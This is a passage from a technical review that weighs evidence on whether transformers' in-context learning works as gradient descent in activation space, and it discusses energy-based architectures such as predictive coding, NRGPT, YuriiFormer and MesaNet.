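$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

and the change due to fine-tuning is the same expression with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine of

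$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14$$

This is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. If the updates are only as long as $z$, the same calculation gives 0.15. When Deutch and colleagues left out the normalization, the average for the smaller GPT model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

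The comparison of attention scores had a different problem. It used the scores themselves, so a fine-tuned model that had barely changed could do well because most of each score was there from the start. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead. They then applied both corrected measures to a network with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt:

| Task | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
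|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the averages are almost identical, at 0.086 for the trained network and 0.088 for the untrained one. A third network, which kept only the trained embeddings and normalization layers, scored higher than both on SST2, MR and Subj. The similarity is therefore not evidence that the model acquired a learning procedure in training. One likely cause is that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both feed information about the same tokens into the same architecture.

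The attention scores are weaker evidence against the hypothesis. The trained network averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, with most of the difference coming from SST5 and Subj. Some of the resemblance may therefore be learned, though the untrained network scored slightly higher on two of the five tasks.

### Layer causality

Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in how information moves through the network. In a forward pass, a layer's change to the hidden state can depend only on the output of earlier layers. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction "layer causality". In fine-tuning, the gradient for that layer's weights passes back from the final loss through all the later layers.

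They devised a form of fine-tuning that is consistent with it. They measured the early-exit loss after each attention layer and updated only that layer's weights to reduce it. No gradient passed between layers.

On average, the new method resembled prompting more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did. The cosine between changes rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores, though both values fell on news classification (AGNews). A cosine of 0.167 still corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees.

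The improvement may have other causes. The layer-by-layer method produced much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each method. They also compared the layer-by-layer method with ordinary fine-tuning of untrained networks, but applying the layer-by-layer method to untrained networks would have been a better control.

Because of layer causality, a forward pass cannot calculate the full gradient exactly, but it could approximate it. The later layers' weights are fixed, so an early layer could learn during training how they usually respond to its output, and then make changes that suit the whole network. Deutch and colleagues therefore reject the strong claim that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the network, but they leave open weaker versions in which only some layers perform gradient descent or in which the layers train a simpler model.

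### Order sensitivity

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished two claims that earlier papers tended to conflate. The first is that some transformer weights can make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, and the second is that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression studies mainly address the first claim.

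Shen and colleagues first tested the effect of example order. If an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the examples must change the predictions of both by the same amount. Gradient descent on the average loss over all examples ignores their order. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied substantially, and more than they did after fine-tuning. Results were similar for Qwen-7B and GPT-J, two other open models.

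Deutch and colleagues replied that the result of gradient descent depends on the order of the examples if it processes them one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment. For example, suppose a model $y = wx$ starts at $w = 0$ and uses a step size of 0.5. Training on the contradictory pairs (1, 2) and then (1, 0) gives $w = 0.5$, while the reverse order gives $w = 1$.

Shen and colleagues also tested two order-dependent methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found in-context learning more sensitive to the order of the examples than either. But they trained for 200 passes through the examples and measured only every 20 passes, and the two methods became less sensitive as training went on. Their results do not show how order-sensitive a single pass would be.

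In GPT-style models, order matters even for layers built to run gradient descent on all the examples at once. Each token can use only the tokens before it, so the update to an early example's label cannot take later examples into account. Suppose two layers of the regression construction, with a multiplier of 0.25, are given the same two contradictory pairs and a query at $x = 1$. If all the examples can attend to one another, the prediction is 0.75 in either order. If they can attend only to earlier tokens, it is 0.75 in the original order and 0.875 in the reverse order. Order sensitivity is therefore good evidence against full-batch fine-tuning as a description of in-context learning, but not against a gradient-based learner inside the activations.

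### Outputs and weights in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues next compared the ten most probable tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. The two lists shared fewer tokens than lists from prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. But most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also had little overlap. The low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore partly reflects how much the result of fine-tuning depends on its settings.

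The difference in accuracy is harder to attribute to those settings. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B reached 42% on news classification and 49% on SST-2. It needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, similar to its accuracy when prompted with only a few. With a single example, the two methods were almost equally accurate, but the best form of fine-tuning varied by task.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model recognise a task it has already learned. The forum post illustrates this with a list of countries and capitals. The model has to infer that the text calls for an answer and not, say, another question. It doesn't need the examples to teach it that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it has already learned this.

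To test the implicit-learner account, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, from either the middle or the end of the network. The results still differed from those of few-shot prompting. But the small model in that account is not one of LLaMA's own matrices, and its loss need not be the next-token loss, so the account does not predict that fine-tuning such a matrix should match prompting. They also could not search all the possible parts of the network.

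They also inspected the weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the key and query matrices copy the input and ignore the label. If inputs and labels each have 4,096 numbers, as LLaMA's hidden states do, each matrix has about 67 million entries, of which 4,096 are ones and the rest, more than 99.99%, are zeros. In LLaMA and GPT-J, the share of near-zero entries was much lower.

This shows that LLaMA does not contain the construction as published, but counting zeros cannot exclude the same computation in another form. The count depends on the coordinates of the hidden state. Rotating these by 45 degrees in two dimensions turns

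$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix has no zeros, but it performs the same computation in the new coordinates. A few attention heads could also perform this computation while the others do something else.

Two further objections concern how a model would acquire such weights. The construction divides its step by the number of examples, $N$, and Shen and colleagues ask how fixed weights could adjust to a different $N$. Softmax attention may partly solve this by averaging over the tokens it attends to. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-J's in-context accuracy hardly changed between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, while its weights kept changing, so in-context learning does not depend on one exact set of weights. This does not rule out the algorithm, because many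 sets of weights can implement it.

### Similar results by different routes

Later work found a much closer match between prompting and fine-tuning by comparing their effects after the final layer. Skianis and Likas fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 16 word pairs per task, using four gradient-based methods. They compared how fine-tuning changed the last token's final-layer hidden state with how putting the same 16 pairs in the prompt changed it. The cosine similarity between the two changes ranged from 0.72 to 0.82.

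The high values do not support the claim of Dai and colleagues. Both methods solved the tasks, with accuracies of 86% to 88% for fine-tuning and 89% for prompting, and hidden states that lead to the same word should be similar however the network computed them. Skianis and Likas also conclude that the updates produce the same result, as any accurate update would. They found that the methods generalized differently. When they reworded the prompts as questions and answers, prompting still reached 89%, but one of the fine-tuned models fell from 88% to 48%.

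Their main experiment tested another explanation of in-context learning, the task vector. According to this account, the examples shift the hidden state by nearly the same vector for every question, and adding that vector to a prompt without examples reproduces much of the examples' effect. Skianis and Likas asked AI models to write tasks into Qwen's weights without gradients. In 89 of 138 annotated runs, the models' main strategy was to insert a task vector.

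A script that added one fixed vector reached 86% on antonyms and 90% on capitals, but only 48% on translation into French and less than 1% on two arithmetic tasks. A fixed vector seems to be enough when the examples only need to indicate a familiar task. For translation and arithmetic, either the script was too crude or the examples' effects vary with the question. The script's success on antonyms and capitals means that some in-context learning requires no fitting procedure.

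### Looking for error-driven updates

Under gradient descent, more surprising outcomes should produce larger updates. When an outcome occurs, the gradient on its logit is its predicted probability minus 1, so an outcome with a predicted probability of 0.1 produces an update nine times as large as one with a probability of 0.9.

Psycholinguists have looked for this pattern in structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered. A verb may occur more often in one structure, such as "gave the boy a book", than in another, such as "gave a book to the boy". If priming involves learning from errors, the less expected structure should have a stronger effect on the next sentence. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found this inverse frequency effect in language models. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026)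 looked for its source inside a model by changing how vectors extracted from the context represent a verb's bias toward one structure.

The effect shows that the update depends on what the model expected, which counts against a simple form of copying in which every example has the same influence. It does not show that the model uses gradient descent, because Bayesian learning also responds more strongly to surprises. Suppose a learner has seen structure A nine times and structure B once, and estimates probabilities from these counts. Another A raises the probability of A from 0.900 to 0.909, whereas another B raises that of B from 0.100 to 0.182, a change nine times as large.

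### Extracting an algorithm from hidden Markov data

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Yijia Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several algorithms at predicting sequences generated by hidden Markov models, a problem whose best solution is known. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a state that nobody observes directly. For example, the weather might change from day to day while an observer sees only whether people carry umbrellas. To predict whether people will carry umbrellas tomorrow, the observer has to infer the likely weather from past observations and also learn how the weather changes.

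The researchers tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 versions of this problem, without fine-tuning. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew the true probabilities. No single algorithm matched the models on every version. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates the hidden model's parameters, because it did well even on short sequences, whereas the language models improved gradually.

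They then examined Qwen-3-1.7B. For each candidate algorithm, they trained a probe to recover the algorithm's current estimate from the model's activation vectors. They also copied the relevant part of an activation vector from one sequence to another and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. Statistics about pairs of neighbouring observations were easy to recover in both of the settings they studied closely, but replacing them had almost no effect in the setting that required tracking the hidden state behind the observations over a long period. In OLMo-2-1B, which performed worse on the task, a probe could recover the ideal estimate, but even replacing the whole activation vector did not change the prediction as expected.

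The best-supported candidate in Qwen was a soft n-gram predictor. It predicts the next observation by applying a matrix $W_t$, fitted to the sequence so far, to the last few observations. Yijia Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn "gradient-descent-like approximations" that use a limited window of recent observations.

The evidence for the limited window is stronger than the evidence for gradient descent. Their family of linear n-gram methods included ridge regression, which does not require iteration, as well as gradient methods. To compare algorithms, they intervened by replacing the predictor's output, which does not reveal how the model obtained $W_t$. They also recovered $W_t$ from the hidden states, but the error was low in early layers, higher in the middle and low again near the end. If successive layers were improving a single estimate of $W_t$, the error would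 probably fall more steadily, unless the middle layers store the estimate in a form that the probe reads poorly.

### Learning functions from examples

A pretrained model can also do regression from numbers written in its prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on up to 49 noisy examples of an unfamiliar function with one to four inputs. The functions were drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each process has a kernel, which determines how similar a function's values are at nearby points and therefore how smooth the function is. If the kernel is known, Gaussian process regression gives the best possible prediction.

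The language models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew. These errors were well below the error expected from copying the nearest example's answer. The models must therefore combine information from several examples, not just recognise a familiar task. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

These results support a description of the models as flexible regressors, but they come from behaviour alone. The mean prediction of Gaussian process regression is

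$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

where $K$ contains the kernel's values for all pairs of examples, $k(x)$ contains those between the examples and the new point, $y$ lists the labels and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. As with the regression transformers of Akyürek and colleagues, both a direct solution and gradient descent can reach this answer, so a learning curve close to the optimum does not show which one the models use.

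Akata and colleagues also asked which kernel best explained the models' predictions. A kernel for very rough functions fitted best, but partly because rough kernels give broader predictions. By the same measure, even predictions made with a smooth kernel appeared to come from a rough one. After a correction, smoother kernels fitted better in some cases, but the models still seemed biased toward functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning them on smooth functions shifted their predictions toward smoother kernels, as did reinforcement learning. The models' predictions from a prompt thus depend on biases that training can change. An explanation based on gradient descent would have to include those biases, for example in the features of the small model or in its starting point.

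## Networks built so that each layer is a gradient step

Most of the evidence so far comes from looking for gradient descent in networks that weren't designed to perform it, but some researchers have designed networks that do. A network has no label at inference, so most of these designs replace the output loss with an energy, a number that depends only on the network's activations and weights. Each step changes the activations in a direction meant to lower the energy.

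### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the retina and grew into a general account of how the brain processes information, as Innocenti describes in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025). In machine learning it is an alternative to backpropagation, the usual way of computing weight changes. The activations $z_l$ of layer $l$ may differ from the value that the previous layer predicts for them, $f(W_l z_{l-1})$. The difference is the layer's error, $\varepsilon_l$. Apart from a factor of one half, *JPC* (2024), which describes a software library for such networks, defines the energy as

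$$E = \frac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert z_l - f(W_l z_{l-1})\rVert^2$$

The activations $z_l$ appear in two terms of this sum, their own error and the next layer's. One gradient step of size $\beta$ is therefore

$$z_l \leftarrow z_l - \beta\,\varepsilon_l + \beta\,W_{l+1}^\top\big(f'(W_{l+1}z_l)\odot\varepsilon_{l+1}\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first correction pulls the layer toward the value predicted for it. The second moves it toward values that would predict the next layer better. The network repeats this step with its weights fixed, typically 15 times or more according to *Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks* (2023). Only then do the weights change, by a gradient step on the same energy. As *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) explains, each weight change needs only the errors and activations of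 neighbouring layers.

Take a network with an input of 1, one hidden activation $z$, weights of 1 and 2, and no nonlinearity. The forward pass gives $z = 1$ and an output of 2. If the correct output is 4, training fixes the output at 4, and the energy becomes

$$E = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + \tfrac12(4-2z)^2$$

With a step size of 0.1, $z$ moves to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7, approaching 1.8. The second term, the output loss, falls from 2 toward 0.08. It does not reach zero because the first term pulls $z$ toward the value that the input predicts.

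This procedure is gradient descent on activations, since every update follows the gradient of $E$. It is also iterative inference, since each layer repeatedly revises one estimate in the same format. It resembles the loss-descent account too, because only the output has an error at the start, so the first step in the example exactly follows the activation gradient of the output loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) shows that the output loss cannot rise while the activations settle if the steps are small enough and the other errors do not oppose this gradient too strongly at the start.

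But this kind of descent needs the label. When a trained classifier of this type receives a new image without a label, the forward pass makes every error zero, so the energy is already at its minimum and further steps change nothing. Only a generative version, which predicts the image, has to search for suitable activations at test time. All layers also update repeatedly over time, whereas an ordinary network would have to take one step per layer.

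Predictive coding has not been tested at the scale of language models. Innocenti found that its energy becomes harder to minimise as networks grow wider and especially deeper. By rescaling the network, he stably trained networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple classification tasks.

### A transformer with an explicit energy

Language models can also learn an energy. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), a transformer assigns an energy to a candidate prediction, and gradient descent improves the candidate. Each step runs the whole transformer, so the descent happens outside the stack of layers.

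In December 2025, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, in *NRGPT* (2025), moved it inside. Their network applies a single block several times, and each application is a step on the energy. For token $A$, one version of the energy is

$$E_A = -\frac1\beta\sum_h \alpha_h\log\sum_{B<A}\exp\big(\beta\, g_B^\top J_h\, g_A\big) - g_A^\top W_2\,\sigma(W_1 g_A)$$

Here $g_A$ is the token's hidden state $x_A$ after normalization, $\beta$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, and the sum over $h$ runs over attention heads. The matrix $J_h$ scores how well two tokens match. With positive weights $\alpha_h$, the first term is low when the token closely matches an earlier one. The second term belongs to the block's small per-token network, called the feedforward network. The update is

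$$x_A \leftarrow x_A - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_A}{\partial g_A}$$

Differentiating the logarithm of a sum of exponentials gives a softmax-weighted average, so the first term produces an attention layer. An ordinary head uses one pair of matrices to determine which tokens match and another to determine what the head adds, whereas NRGPT uses $J_h$ for both.

The update is not automatically gradient descent, because it differentiates with respect to $g_A$ but changes $x_A$. If earlier tokens stand still, a small step changes the energy by about

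$$-\frac1r\,\nabla E_A^\top\,\Gamma P\,\eta^\top\,\nabla E_A$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the scaling factors in the normalization, $r$ is a positive number, and $P$ removes the part of a change that the normalization cancels. Choosing $\eta = c\,\Gamma$ with $c > 0$ means this change cannot be positive. That is the first condition for guaranteed descent.

The other condition is that earlier tokens have settled, since their movement can raise $E_A$. The first token has no predecessors, so its energy falls until it settles. The second token can then settle, and so on through the text. The main models trained on web text took 6 or 12 steps on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so for most tokens, earlier tokens could still be moving when the network produced its output, and a fall in energy would not be guaranteed.

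Dehmamy and colleagues tested the theory on nested list problems, such as finding the maximum or median of some numbers. With $\eta$ chosen to guarantee descent, the energy was always lower after 30 steps than at the start, although individual tokens' energies sometimes rose during those steps. A 100-step model with an unconstrained $\eta$ also converged, and it solved every problem. Training can therefore produce convergence that the proof does not guarantee.

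They also report that models that meet the conditions for gradient descent are not necessarily the best. Their comparison on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, shows the drawback of the wider design. The recurrent GPT in the table repeats one ordinary block and has no energy function.

| Model | Loss at equal width | Parameters | Loss at similar size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, separate layers | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 | 124 million |
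| Recurrent GPT | 3.45 | 85 million | 3.08 | 126 million |
| NRGPT | 3.47 | 90 million | 3.30 | 128 million |

At equal width, NRGPT did almost as well as the recurrent GPT, so most of its deficit there comes from repeating a block and having fewer parameters. At similar size, the energy-based block added 0.22 to the loss. NRGPT scored highest on MMLU, with 29.3% against 28.0% for GPT, but guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about models this small.

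The energy can also fall without the output loss falling. Training requires only that the hidden state yield the right next token after a fixed number of steps, not that lower energy mean a better prediction. NRGPT therefore demonstrates iterative inference on a learned objective, but not descent on the output loss.

### Attention and feedforward layers as two gradient steps

Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, in *YuriiFormer* (2026), kept the separate layers of an ordinary transformer and interpreted each block as two gradient steps. Attention acts on an interaction energy, which depends on pairs of tokens:

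$$\mathcal{E}(X) = \sum_{i,j} e^{\langle x_i,\,x_j\rangle}$$

With a suitable definition of distance, the gradient for token $i$ is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{E} = \frac{\sum_j x_j\,e^{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}$$

which is softmax attention without its learned matrices. The feedforward network acts on a potential energy, a sum of separate terms for each token. If the derivative of that energy is the nonlinearity $\sigma$, a gradient step has the form of a feedforward layer, again without learned matrices.

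In the bare formula, without the matrices, adding the gradient moves tokens toward similar tokens and raises $\mathcal{E}$. A real layer multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix $V_t$, so the increase is no longer guaranteed. If $V_t$ is minus the identity, the layer lowers $\mathcal{E}$. Other choices of $V_t$ may raise or lower it, depending on the tokens. Zimin and colleagues therefore describe optimization algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers", and do not claim that transformers consistently minimise or maximise a fixed energy.

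The analogy suggested a new architecture. Nesterov's method is a form of momentum. It keeps a velocity, a running combination of past steps, and computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current position. YuriiFormer adds a velocity $V$ to the hidden states $X$. The attention half of a block becomes

$$X^{\text{in}} = X + \mu V,\qquad V \leftarrow \beta V + \gamma\,\mathrm{Attn}(X^{\text{in}}),\qquad X \leftarrow X + V$$

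where $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned numbers. The feedforward half works the same way. On OpenWebText, the best validation loss fell from 2.990 to 2.920 in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 2.758 to 2.702 in one with 354 million. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.8% in the smaller model and from 35.5% to 36.8% in the larger one.

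These gains are weak evidence that the original layers were gradient steps. With momentum, a block's update is added in full once and then again in shrinking amounts at later steps. This gives the network extra connections between layers, which could help whether or not the updates are gradients. The momentum models also learned a separate table of starting velocities for the vocabulary. In the smaller model, this table added 38.6 million parameters that the published count leaves out, almost a third of the model's stated size. The look-ahead step that distinguishes Nesterov's method from simpler momentum accounted for only 0.005 of the improvement in the smaller model and 0.003 in the larger one.

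### The weight sharing that a true gradient needs

In May 2026, Xu, Couturier and colleagues, in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026), worked out which weights a layer has to share for its update to be an exact gradient step. Their attention energy is similar to NRGPT's, but each layer has its own. For a token with hidden state $h_i$, the layer introduces a variable $x_i$ that starts at $h_i$, and it holds the context fixed:

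$$\epsilon(x_i) = -\tau\sum_k\log\sum_{j\le i}\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\,(W_K^k h_j)^\top W_Q^k x_i\Big)$$

Here $k$ counts the heads. One gradient step of size 1 gives multi-head attention with two restrictions. The key matrix must equal the value matrix, and the query matrix must also serve as the output matrix:

$$W_K = W_V,\qquad W_Q = W_O$$

Whatever such a head adds to a token therefore also counts toward its matching score. A head that finds a token by one feature and copies another must use the same matrices for both.

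A general fact about gradients explains why some restriction of this kind is necessary. If an update is the gradient of a smooth energy at every hidden state, the matrix of its derivatives must be symmetric. For one ordinary head with a fixed context, that matrix is

$$\frac1\tau\,W_O^\top W_V\,C\,W_K^\top W_Q$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the context's hidden states, weighted by attention. Sharing the weights makes the matrix symmetric, while four unrelated matrices generally do not. Some updates cannot lower any energy. A layer that turns a two-dimensional hidden state by 10 degrees brings it back to its starting point after 36 applications, so no fixed quantity can have fallen at every step. The linear loss that Dherin and colleagues described can make any single update look like a gradient step, but one energy has to fit the layer's updates at all hidden states.

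The feedforward network needs a restriction too. Current models often use a gated version, which multiplies the output of one matrix by a nonlinear function of the output of a second matrix, then projects the result back with a third. In the energy-based version, the third matrix is the transpose of the second. The derivation also treats the gate as a constant, although in practice it depends on the same hidden state, so each energy function is specific to one layer and one starting state.

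Encoding position is also difficult. Llama models do it by rotating keys and queries. Under the energy view, this would make a token's value depend on which token is attending to it, and would use considerably more memory. Xu and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty for distance from the attention score.

They compared the layers with Llama-style baselines of 86 to 162 million parameters. At equal dimensions, the energy-based attention layers had about half as many parameters as the baseline's, and the energy-based feedforward layers about two-thirds as many. Replacing ordinary attention raised perplexity only slightly (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token). Replacing the feedforward network raised it more, but widening the replacement to match the baseline's parameter count gave slightly better results than the baseline, though it required more computation. Models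 made entirely of energy-based layers, with two gradient steps per layer, reached perplexity comparable to the baselines'.

Taking two steps instead of one consistently helped the energy-based layers, while applying an ordinary attention or feedforward layer twice brought little or no gain. The two procedures differ in more than weight sharing, since the energy-based version also holds the context fixed between steps. Still, one would expect this result if the shared weights made the step reusable and ordinary training did not. Three or more steps gave no consistent gain in the language models. On synthetic regression problems, increasing the number of steps up to eight generally reduced the error, but not every increase did.

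These results suggest that the restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly at this scale, so an ordinary transformer could come close to satisfying them without losing much. But ordinary training doesn't impose them. A standard layer with four unconstrained attention matrices and rotary positions is not, in general, a gradient step on these energies, which counts against interpreting transformers literally as energy minimisers.

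### When training raises the energy

The energy view also makes a prediction about trained networks: if every layer is a descent step on a common energy, that energy should fall all the way to the last layer. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), examined this in a simplified model that favours the energy view. They described the tokens by a probability distribution $\mu$ on a sphere, as if there were infinitely many, and treated depth $t$ as continuous. Attention uses the same symmetric matrix $A$ at every depth, and tokens receive a small amount of random noise. The energy is

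$$E(\mu) = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Ent}(\mu) - \frac12\iint e^{\langle x,\,Ay\rangle}\,d\mu(x)\,d\mu(y)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the noise and the entropy term $\mathrm{Ent}(\mu)$ is higher when tokens are more concentrated. The second term has the opposite sign to the interaction energy in YuriiFormer, so moving similar tokens together lowers it. With no feedforward network, attention and noise lower $E$ continuously and the tokens gather into a cluster.

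Isobe and colleagues then trained only the feedforward network, with a penalty on large weights. They proved that a single training step can already raise the energy near the last layer, provided that moving tokens out of the cluster would reduce the output loss. For fully optimized weights and a sufficiently deep network of total depth $T$, they proved that the energy's excess over its minimum is at most

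$$C\big(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\big)$$

for positive constants $C$ and $a$. The tokens can therefore be far from the cluster near the input and near the output, but must stay close to it in between. The late escape happens because the output loss depends only on where the tokens end up. Attention would undo an early push before the tokens reached the output, so training saves the effort for the last layers.

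In simulations with 64 tokens, clustering, a long plateau and a late escape appeared in all 20 runs at the reference setting. Stronger noise blurred the first two phases. The proofs assume that the tokens start fairly close to a cluster, and Isobe and colleagues stress that they did not measure pretrained transformers.

The result nevertheless exposes a weakness in the energy view. Attention in this model is an exact descent step, yet the trained network as a whole raises attention's energy when that reduces the output loss. Adding a potential energy for the feedforward network, as Zimin and colleagues do, lets one say that each layer lowers the total, but the total is a different function at every layer because the feedforward weights change with depth. A sequence of steps on changing functions can lead almost anywhere, so calling it descent predicts little about where the hidden state will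 go.

### Layers that solve a regression

Other designs build in the implicit-learner account. Their layers keep a linear model $\Phi$ in the activations and fit it to pairs of keys and values from the text. In DeltaNet, each new token triggers one gradient step on the squared error for its own pair:

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The layer then applies $\Phi_t$ to the current query. The steps follow the order of the text, whereas in the regression construction for small transformers, each layer takes another step on the same examples.

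Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, in *MesaNet* (2025), replaced the single step with an almost complete solution. At every token, their layer looks for the model that minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2 + \frac12\operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top)$$

The factors $\zeta_{ti}$ let the layer forget old tokens, and $\Lambda$ penalises large entries in $\Phi$. Applied to the query $q_t$, the best model gives

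$$\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,k_ik_i^\top+\Lambda\Big)^{-1}q_t$$

The layer stores the two sums and updates them as text arrives, so it does not have to keep earlier tokens. It uses conjugate gradient, an iterative method, instead of inverting the matrix. Conjugate gradient converges much faster than plain gradient descent because it chooses search directions that do not undo earlier progress. Thirty iterations give a nearly exact answer.

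Suppose the keys 1 and 2 have the values 2 and 4. Starting from a weight of zero with $\beta = 0.2$, DeltaNet updates the weight to 0.4 and then to 1.68, so it predicts 5.04 for a query of 3. With no forgetting and $\Lambda = 0.1$, the MesaNet layer computes a weight of $10/5.1 \approx 1.96$ and predicts 5.88, which is closer to the true value of 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, varying only the layer that mixes information between tokens. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting mechanism to DeltaNet.

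| Layer | Average perplexity | Reasoning with wider context | Recall from the text | Unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 43.9% | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Softmax attention | similar to MesaNet | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |

Gated DeltaNet is the fairer comparison because, like MesaNet, it can forget. Solving the regression almost completely lowered perplexity by 0.08, less than half of the 0.18 reduction from forgetting. It also required roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as simple linear attention. A rule that stopped the solver once its error was small enough cut the average to about nine iterations without hurting predictions. Cutting the iterations equally everywhere hurt predictions more, especially late in the text, because one or two heads in each layer solve a regression that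 gets harder as the text grows.

A layer built to fit its context may work in some other way. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied layers that train a small network on keys and values as they read. They retrained such models from scratch with the sign of the inner gradient reversed, so that each inner step made the fit worse. A language model's perplexity was slightly lower, and so better, with the reversed sign (16.19) than with the normal one (16.43). In the original models, extra inner steps usually improved the fit but made the predictions worse. They conclude that these layers are a form of linear attention, in which the learned value matrix can absorb the change of sign.

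This criticism applies less directly to DeltaNet and MesaNet. The language model in that experiment used an inner loss that rewards a large dot product between the output and the value. The gradient of this loss with respect to the output is the negative of the value, regardless of the current error, so flipping the sign of the values undoes the reversal. The gradient of DeltaNet's squared error also depends on the current prediction. Reversing it would make the model amplify its old content along each new key, and flipping the values cannot correct that.

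MesaNet shows that in-context regression can be part of a competitive language model at this scale. But it recalled ten percentage points less than a transformer, which suggests that ordinary transformers also do something besides this regression. If softmax attention worked mainly by fitting a linear model of this size to the text, MesaNet should recall about as much, because its layers fit such a model almost perfectly. Softmax attention probably recalls more because it keeps every earlier token available, while MesaNet has to compress them into matrices of fixed size.

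## Experiments proposed to tell the accounts apart

Researchers know which function a network descends if they built it out of gradient steps, but they have to find this out for an ordinary trained network. Most of the evidence so far fits several accounts. The 2023 post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* ends with three questions for further research, and a comment thread below it adds a mechanism to look for.

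### Three questions from 2023

The post first asked whether one can write softmax attention as a gradient update, and of what function. Several papers now offer a function. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) uses the energy of a Hopfield network, a model of memory that retrieves stored patterns from a cue. If the columns of $X$ are the patterns, $\xi$ is the cue and $\beta$ sets how selective the retrieval is, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ gives

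$$\xi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\xi + \alpha X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

A step of size 1 is an attention layer in which the patterns serve as both keys and values. A layer with a residual connection adds the weighted average to $\xi$ without shrinking $\xi$ first. But the sum points in the same direction as the result of a step of size one half, so a later normalization can remove the difference in length.

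*Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) derives softmax attention from one gradient step on a free energy averaged over the heads. *Tree Attention* (2024) puts no restriction on the keys and values. It introduces an extra vector $\zeta$ and the function

$$F(\zeta) = \log\sum_a \exp(q\cdot k_a + \zeta\cdot v_a)$$

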